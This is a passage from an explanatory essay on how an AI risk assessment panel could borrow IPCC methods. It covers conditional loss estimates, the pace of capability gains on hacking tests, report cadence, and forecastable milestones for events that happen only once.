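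Climate damage also depends on human choices, so the Working Group ran its models under five scenarios. An AI panel can likewise publish conditional estimates, such as the annual losses with and without a particular safeguard. A regulator needs to know the difference between the two anyway. However, only one of the two conditions will come true, so nobody can check the other estimate directly.

### The speed of change

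The IPCC published six full assessments in 37 years. Murray and colleagues report that the best-known AI models could solve 12.5 percent of the problems in one hacking test in May 2024, while a model from late 2025 solved 55 percent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI systems able to design their own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Anthropic develops AI systems, so it has inside knowledge and a commercial interest in how people see them.

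Morse and colleagues suggest annual reports, six-monthly updates and special reports on urgent topics. A panel could also publish a formula that links test scores to expected losses, as the cyberattack models do, so that agencies can enter a new score without waiting for the next report. The formula stops being useful once AI systems solve the whole test. Even with faster reports, agencies would need a deadline for adopting new findings. The official US values in 2021 still used the ECS curve based on AR4, long after AR5 had come out.

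### One-off events

A more basic objection is that ECS is a physical property with a true value, while a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor accept probabilities for asteroid impacts because scientists can count thousands of small impacts and use physics to extrapolate to large ones, but they see nothing similar for AI.

But the Earth is also a single case, so the probability curve for ECS describes how uncertain scientists are about one number, not how often different values occur. The curve is useful because new evidence can change it, as it did between 1979 and 2021, when the width of the likely range shrank from 3 °C to 1.5 °C. In the 2022 tournament on extinction risks, by contrast, few participants changed their minds after months of debate.

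An AI panel can get closer to the climate case by making estimates that evidence can correct within a few years. It could forecast how often an AI system will complete a network attack without human help, how much AI speeds up AI research, or how many attacks a safeguard stops. Experts who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe could then at least find out which of them had been wrong about the steps towards one, though these forecasts would not establish the probability itself.
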